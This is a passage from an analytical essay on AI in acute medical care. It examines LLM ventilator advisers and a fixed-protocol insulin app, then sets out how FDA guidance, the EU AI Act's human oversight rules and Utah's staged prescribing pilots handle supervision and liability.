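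Bean and colleagues cite one study in which software alone read chest X-rays better than radiologists, whether or not the radiologists used it, and another in which a language model alone outperformed physicians on diagnostic problems. But triage also requires deciding what to do. In the tests of models alone, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7 per cent of responses but chose the right course of action in only 64.7 per cent.

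Ranji (2026) argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that clinicians still do better than AI at real-world triage. He may be right, but neither Bean's study nor Ramaswamy's can show it, because doctors set the correct answers in both and were not tested themselves. A fair comparison would give a model and a triage nurse the same emergency patients and check both sets of judgments against the patients' outcomes. For someone who cannot reach a nurse, the relevant alternative is an internet search, and chatbots offered no advantage over that in Bean's study.

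### Language models that choose ventilator settings

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can also manage treatment. VentAgent, built by Hao and colleagues, sets the ventilator for patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome. Every 30 minutes it receives 24 measurements and chooses six settings, including the oxygen concentration and the size and rate of breaths.

The system uses a language model in several roles. One describes the patient's condition and lists the limits that apply. Two more propose settings, one focused on oxygen and the other on carbon dioxide, each with a cautious, a standard and an aggressive option. Three reviewers assess the options for lung protection, oxygen supply and blood acidity, and a coordinator makes the final choice. A separate audit step checks the work at each stage and can require another attempt. The process produces a written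 record of the reasoning that clinicians can read.

Hao and colleagues tested VentAgent on 100 virtual patients in a physiological simulator, for 24 simulated hours each. Among severely ill patients, the rate of dangerously acidic blood caused by too little breathing was 8 per cent, compared with 37 per cent when the researchers gave the same language model only a few examples. Breaths of an unsafe size fell from 19 to 1 per cent. The main comparison covered only other ways of prompting the same model, GPT-4o mini, so the results do not show whether VentAgent beats an existing automatic ventilator mode such as INTELLiVENT-ASV.

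The system's audit step intervened in 11.5 per cent of planning steps for severely ill patients, and 94.2 per cent of those interventions restored a safe result. If the other 5.8 per cent left the plan unsafe, about one unsafe plan would get through every three days of treatment (0.115 × 0.058 × 48 steps a day). The audit also appears to use the same language model as the rest of the system, so it may miss the same problems.

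Hao and colleagues insist that VentAgent must advise a clinician and never replace one. Because a language model's output varies, they also require physical limits, such as pressure valves, that override the software. But too little ventilation was the more common problem in the severe cases, and a valve cannot supply missing air. The patient then depends on the clinician and on alarms separate from the language model. VentAgent makes a decision every 30 minutes, so a clinician could realistically check each one.

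A simulator also leaves out much of what goes wrong at the bedside. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator may not reproduce sensor noise, ventilator delays or real lung mechanics, and they plan to use a physical test lung next. Their results do not show what VentAgent would do if an oxygen probe slipped.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a similar adviser, VDSS, described in *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning*. Several of the researchers worked on both systems, so the two papers are not fully independent. VDSS proposes a change, checks it against fixed safety rules written in ordinary code, and waits for a clinician to accept or reject it. If the clinician rejects the change, VDSS uses their reason to revise the part of the plan at fault.

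The researchers tested VDSS by replaying past intensive care records with 7,447 ventilator settings and measuring how closely it predicted the next setting staff had chosen. With GPT-5.2 as the underlying model, VDSS had an average squared error of 0.102, compared with 0.343 for GPT-5.2 alone. Clinicians who reviewed 100 of its decisions rated it 4.11 out of 5 overall, compared with 2.63 for GPT-5.2 alone.

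VDSS was scored on how closely it matched past staff decisions, which is a limited measure of quality. If staff made a mistake, VDSS scored well by repeating it and badly by proposing something better. No patient received the recommended settings, so nobody knows whether they would have helped.

VDSS also learns each clinician's preferences, such as small steps over large ones, from the recommendations they accept. In a test with one clinician, rejections fell over 100 decisions. Fewer rejections save time, but a system that learns to propose what a doctor already prefers is less likely to catch that doctor's mistakes. It may also encourage automation bias, because people have less reason to question advice they agree with.

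Speed limits what VDSS could do in an emergency. On a computer with one graphics card, it took an average of 305 seconds per decision, and up to 7 per cent of runs did not finish. A patient whose ventilator has stopped may have less than two minutes. The version that ran locally also used smaller models, and the smallest scored only 3.22 out of 5. The better-rated GPT-5.2 version relies on an outside service, so it needs the hospital's internet connection. VDSS could therefore help only with gradual adjustments.

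### A language model around a fixed protocol

UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, does not use its language model to set insulin doses. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how the app works. A healthcare provider enters a treatment plan with the insulin type, starting and maximum doses, glucose targets and the rule for changing the dose. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice, text or a connected glucose meter. The software then computes the insulin instructions from that plan.

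According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026), the company behind UpDoc announced in June 2026 that UpDoc was the first medical software FDA had cleared to use language models that talk to patients. FDA's summary describes a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service" but does not mention a language model. It requires any later change to preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning the same inputs always give the same dose. *The Weekly Inference*, from the law firm Steptoe, explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose.

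According to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), the agency cleared UpDoc as a drug dose calculator on 23 December 2025, eight months before it published its discussion paper on generative AI. The company showed that UpDoc was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an existing insulin-dosing product. As evidence, FDA's summary lists software documentation and tests in which patients and healthcare providers used UpDoc, but no clinical study.

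This design removes the serious risk of a language model inventing a dose. Testers can check the dosing rule thoroughly, and it will not vary between runs. But the rule still gets its inputs from the conversation. If a patient says "one hundred and fifteen" and the software records 150, the rule will correctly compute a dose for the wrong reading, just as an oxygen controller responds to a wrong reading when its probe slips.

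The app's fixed dosing rule limits the harm from recording errors because doses cannot exceed the provider's maximum and are based on an average of several readings. If two readings of 115 are correct and a third is entered as 150, the average rises only to about 127. But the FDA's summary does not report how often the conversation records a reading or symptom wrongly, and that error rate matters as much as the accuracy of the dosing rule.

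UpDoc's design would be harder to apply to emergencies, where someone has to recognise the problem before any protocol can start. Its safety protocols cover only non-emergency episodes of low or high blood sugar. That limit is sensible, because a patient with dangerously low blood sugar may be unconscious or too confused to answer questions.

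## What regulators require of the software and of the people who oversee it

Software that advises patients, such as UpDoc, counts as a medical device under US law, but software that advises doctors and nurses may not. This can depend on whether they have time to check the advice. Congress made this distinction in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains how the agency applies it. The guidance creates no legal duties of its own.

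### Advice that nobody has time to review

Software for professionals stays outside device regulation only if it meets four criteria. It must not process medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood result. It must offer recommendations without replacing or directing the professional's judgement. It must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

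FDA recommends that developers meet the last criterion by stating in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, and how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should also show when patient information is missing. In one of FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent, but the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs or the factors that most influenced each suggestion. The program fails the criterion and is a device because a doctor cannot check its suggestions.

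However well software explains its advice, FDA does not accept that it meets the criterion if it supports "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision", because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the explanation. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias. A hurried doctor may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because no alert appeared. An alarm that searches patients' records for signs of stroke or sepsis is therefore a device, even if it never processes an image or a signal.

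In FDA's examples, a change in urgency can move similar software across the line.

| Subject | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA oversees the software as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Predicts future events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Back pain | Recommends a care pathway for chronic pain | Recommends a pathway for acute pain after an injury |
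| Lung transplant | Estimates the risk of death within 90 days and a year | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

Software classified as a medical device can still be used, and much of the checking moves from the bedside to the regulator. This is reasonable when nobody at the bedside has time to do it. But FDA's check can be limited. Most AI-enabled devices need only a 510(k) notification, so an emergency alert may get neither a careful review by the doctor who receives it nor a trial in patients.

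Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA also left open which decisions count as time-critical, as it had in 2022. FDA's examples suggest a cutoff closer to days than minutes. FDA counts software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, though the admission may be days away. Epic's sepsis alerts typically came an hour or more before clinicians acted, which is long enough to read an explanation. FDA's caution still makes sense for these alerts, because a doctor who opens one doesn't know whether this patient has seven hours or one. But a developer could relabel a 24-hour forecast as a one-month forecast, and nurses might use it in the same way.

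### Strep throat and stroke

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper addresses generative AI that may act as well as advise. Its risk grid has one axis for how independently the software operates, from informing to acting alone, and another for the consequence of a wrong output.

FDA's comparison of strep throat and stroke shows why it wants to consider both how independently software acts and how much harm it could cause. As Crowell & Moring explain, software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat would pose less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself, even though both act equally independently. A needless antibiotic may cause a rash or, rarely, a severe allergic reaction, but the patient can usually stop taking it. A clot-dissolving drug can save brain tissue if a clot is blocking an artery, but if the stroke comes from a bleed,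 the drug makes the bleeding worse, and doctors may be unable to reverse it in time.

Advice alone can also rank high on the grid. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives the example of telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make such advice less directive. FDA would also judge whole conversations, because a chat can begin with general information and end with an instruction. Sending everybody to the emergency department would also count as a harm.

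Neither axis measures the harm of waiting for a person. Brain tissue dies while a stroke patient waits for treatment, so a hospital an hour from the nearest specialist faces a risk whether or not it waits for one. An AI device that did the job of an implanted defibrillator would fall in the highest-risk corner of the grid, where it should need the strongest evidence, but no one could supervise it.

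### Examining software as if it were a doctor

The FDA is considering a competence test for software that accepts any question, loosely modelled on how the medical profession examines and licenses doctors. The reasoning is that such software can't be tested on every case it might meet, and doctors aren't either. The manufacturer would test the finished product, with its prompts and safeguards, instead of the underlying language model.

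The first part is a set of benchmarks, which Innolitics lists as ten elements. Several address weaknesses that showed up in tests of chatbots and ventilator advisers:

- how quickly the software recognises an emergency and escalates it as a conversation develops
- whether it admits uncertainty or hands over to a clinician when it should
- whether it calculates doses correctly for a patient's weight and kidney function, and rejects implausible values
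- whether its answers hold up across repeated runs and rewordings
- whether software that carries out several steps by itself stops for a person before an irreversible one

Manufacturers could carry out the second part, clinical confirmation, in five ways. They could run the software on past patients' data, or let it run unseen alongside normal care and compare its output with what staff did. They could also use trained actors as patients, have clinicians judge its output on real cases, or run a prospective study. FDA would not require a prospective study for every device.

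The comparison with doctors has a weakness, because a doctor who passes an examination has also spent years with patients, so the examiner can assume much that the examination didn't test. A model may pass the same questions and fail on a case that any nurse would recognise, or the questions may have been in its training data. FDA names such contamination as a problem with public benchmarks. Trained actors are a better test, but they know their symptoms by heart, whereas in the study by Bean and colleagues the main trouble was that users left important facts out.

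FDA Law Blog objects that FDA's paper does not discuss how to write design requirements for software whose output varies and whose underlying model may change. Manufacturers normally write these requirements first and derive their pass marks from them. For software that advises on ventilator settings, someone would still have to decide how often it may propose a dangerous setting.

### Less certainty before approval, more monitoring after it

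The most contested idea in the paper is that FDA might accept more uncertainty before approval if the manufacturer monitors the device closely afterwards. According to Crowell & Moring, the manufacturer would repeat the benchmarks from time to time, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations or decisions, and watch for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, data or the underlying model change. Another company usually owns that model and can update it without asking the device's manufacturer.

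Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before approval tests one version of the software in one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a stake in the outcome, since its clients would save money before their first sale, but its argument can still be true. CrowdStrike's update and the rare faults in the earlier testing examples are the kind of problem that appears only in wide use.

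Monitoring is a poor substitute for evidence when each error is severe. Suppose a device makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 uses and clinicians review 5 per cent of cases. On average they will see their first such error after 20,000 uses, when about 20 patients will have been affected. That is tolerable if the harm is a needless course of antibiotics, but not if it is a brain haemorrhage. Reviewers may also miss the pattern, because some stroke patients bleed even when the treatment was right. For life support, monitoring can add to the evidence but replace very little of it.

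FDA has adopted none of this. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy, and does not settle whether the agency has the legal power to do these things. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. According to FDA Law Blog, FDA may need new powers to carry out the monitoring ideas, and it has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. Meanwhile, FDA decides case by case, as it did with UpDoc.

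### What the EU's AI Act demands of oversight

US guidance asks whether a professional can check the software. The EU's AI Act requires the developer to make oversight possible. Its rule is Article 14, which covers "high-risk" AI systems, and the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page includes the amendments of July 2026. Developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to the task must be able to:

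- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. The developer can build them into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out.

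Article 14 requires less than a human in the loop, because a person does not have to approve each action. Its only rule about confirming individual results applies to systems that identify people by physical features, such as their faces. A ventilator that runs automatically under supervision could therefore comply. Because halting a ventilator is not safe, its stop button would have to switch it to a fallback mode that keeps delivering breaths. It is unclear whether a clinician's checks between shocks would count as effective oversight of an implanted defibrillator that used a learned model.

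The Act also treats oversight as an addition to a system that is already sound. Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, data governance, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among these requirements. Under IEC 62304, a human check can lower the software's safety class and so reduce the work of building it, whereas the AI Act does not relax its other requirements because a person oversees the system.

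Article 26 obliges the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together with Article 14, this roughly covers the conditions for oversight that van de Sande and colleagues set, apart from time, which is the main gap. Neither article sets how many patients one person may watch or how quickly that person must be able to reach them. A hospital could train its nurses well and give them full authority, but station them too far away to help.

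The Act may also treat two machines differently even though they do the same job, because its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A conventional oxygen controller may therefore fall outside Article 14, while one that learned its rule from patient records falls under it. The device regulation applies to both.

### Two sets of rules for one device

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an outside body to assess it before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects this to cover the vast majority of AI-enabled medical devices. MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade association, asked for the AI requirements to apply only through the device regulation, and the European Parliament proposed a version of this. The final amendment, known as the Digital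 Omnibus, kept medical devices under both laws but eased the overlap for machinery.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendment is in force and that the high-risk duties will apply to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Until then, Article 14 does not bind the maker of an AI-controlled ventilator. The Commission can also lift particular AI Act duties where device law already contains equivalent ones. The amendment narrows the term "safety component" so that features used only for convenience or efficiency no longer count, unless their failure would endanger health. A battery-saving feature in a ventilator would still count if its failure could stop the machine.

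MedTech Europe's complaint about duplication has some force, since documenting the same risk twice does not make anyone safer. The argument against relying on the device regulation alone is that it has no article devoted to human oversight, so removing the AI Act would also remove the clearest statement of what an overseer must be able to do. The dispute will continue in the revision of the device rules. Taylor Wessing reports that the Commission's December 2025 proposal would make those rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

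### Utah's staged release

Utah is testing a different approach, in which oversight starts strict and loosens as evidence accumulates. A state office can temporarily suspend particular state rules for one company. A pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets an app from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the patient scans their face and enters a medical history, and the software scores the acne and picks one of eight creams or gels. The pilot covers adults with mild or moderate acne and, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, excludes patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems.

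In Utah's pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the software prescribes by itself and physicians review every case afterwards. After that, they check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports weekly checks and HealthDay monthly ones, of at least 10 per cent of prescriptions.

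Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) sets out two conditions the company must meet before advancing, besides reaching the required number. The software must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95 per cent of the time, and it must not miss any "hard stop", a patient who should not have the drug or whom a physician must see at once. Nolla already reports agreement above 96 per cent in real cases.

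The second condition matters more for safety, but meeting it is weaker evidence than it seems. If 10 of the first 100 patients have a hard stop and the software catches them all, the reasoning behind the 3/n rule shows that it could still miss about one in four such patients. With 50 among the first 500, it could still miss about 6 per cent, which may be acceptable for face cream but not for life-critical care.

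Utah has already had to correct a similar measure in an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The first plan loosened oversight after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medicines must now reach 250 separately, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A few common drugs could have made up most of the original total, leaving rarer ones almost untested, just as hours of uneventful ventilation provide little evidence of how software would perform in an emergency.

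The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and warned that the software would approve renewals without adequate clinical oversight. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from it. Nolla met with the board before launching, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee Nolla's prescription reviews.

### Could life support follow the same stages?

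Reviewing the software's decisions afterwards works for acne because harm develops slowly enough for a physician to step in. An unsuitable cream is likely to cause red or peeling skin, and a physician who looks the next day can tell the patient to stop using it. The physician is in effect still supervising, but may take about a day to intervene. That delay is too long for a ventilator, because the patient could die before the review.

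The stages could still be adapted. The right-hand column below is one possible version for an automatic ventilator.

| Stage | Acne prescriptions | Automatic ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| First | Physicians approve every prescription | The software proposes each change and a clinician accepts or rejects it |
| Second | Physicians review every case afterwards | The software acts while a nurse stays in the room, and a specialist reads its log every shift |
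| Third | Physicians check a sample | One nurse covers several rooms, and reviewers examine every rescue as well as a sample |

A manufacturer could also begin earlier by running the software with its output hidden while staff choose the settings. That would expose gross errors, such as lowering the oxygen when a probe reads too high. It would not show how patients respond to the software's choices, because they would be treated with the staff's settings.

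In the second stage, a nurse who can act at once replaces later review, except for slow harms such as a rise in oxygen that lasts all night.

The third stage is the difficult one because takeover time grows as attention falls. In a letter to the state criticising the design of such pilots, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) warned that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Episodic review is a quality concern in acne care, but it leaves a patient who cannot breathe alone unsupervised during most of the minutes in which the machine could fail.

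The trials would also need more patients. If 500 patients were treated without a death caused by the software, that would show only that the death rate is below about one in 170, a limit too high for a ventilator. The third stage for a ventilator would need a study about as large as the rescue study that FDA required for Sedasys, with separate counts for the sickest patients.

Utah's pilots have so far excluded emergency and acute care and patients whose condition is unstable. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it becomes less willing to run a test as the harm from a wrong answer becomes greater and harder to undo. Federal law also limits the state. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needed FDA review.

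### Who answers when the machine is wrong

Every Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name because Utah wants an identifiable person to be responsible, although no clinician writes the prescriptions after the first stage. The company must also insure itself against harm from the AI or show that it can pay for such harm, and its terms of use may not broadly disclaim liability. Patients keep their right to sue. By the third stage, however, up to nine in ten of the prescriptions a named clinician is responsible for may be ones that no physician has looked at.

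Holland & Knight report that the state agreed not to enforce certain professional conduct rules against the company and some of its clinicians, for this service only. Patients can still sue them for malpractice. This arrangement is fair if the physician helped to write the protocol and can halt the service, but not if the company needed the physician only for a licence.

In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures, since they are best placed to manage them. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told the Los Angeles Times, in remarks that HealthDay reported, that AI tools should not practise medicine alone and that he doubts they can meet the standards doctors must meet. But the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors, said in 2024 that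 a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they fit different situations. The federation's rule suits a doctor who chooses a tool and has time to question it, as FDA's decision-support criteria assume, while the AMA's rule suits software that acts alone. Life support under supervision falls between these cases, because a nurse oversees the ventilator but did not choose it and may have less than two minutes to correct it.

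The US Chamber of Commerce has backed federal limits on separate state AI laws, so that developers would not have to meet many different sets of duties. If Congress removed those duties and put nothing in their place, injured patients would depend more on ordinary malpractice law, where the clinician is the usual defendant. By contrast, the EU's revised product liability directive, due to take effect in December 2026, will treat software as a product, so an injured patient will be able to claim against the manufacturer of defective software without proving negligence.

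If a loose probe reads too high, an automatic ventilator could lower the oxygen without an alarm while the nurse is in the next room. Blaming the nurse would complete the shift of responsibility from developers to clinicians that Toro-Tobon and colleagues described. It would also give the manufacturer no reason to add a second sensor and the hospital no reason to change its staffing. The operator at Tyler who pressed "P" was in much the same position as this nurse.

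It would make more sense to hold each party responsible for what it controls. The manufacturer would answer for the sensor and the controller, the hospital for how many patients each nurse watches, and the nurse for ignoring a warning when there was time to act. Industry objects that manufacturers cannot control how hospitals use their machines, and might keep useful ones off the market. Fear of lawsuits already put some managers off Sedasys.

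Manufacturers can partly answer that objection by stating the conditions of use, but this also lets them shift the risk to the hospital. Hamilton Medical's risk analysis assumes that a qualified professional is always available at the bedside, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows a developer to leave some oversight measures to the hospital. A regulator can accept such a condition as written or ask for proof that staff can meet it. For Sedasys, the FDA asked for proof through an alarm study, which Ethicon never completed.
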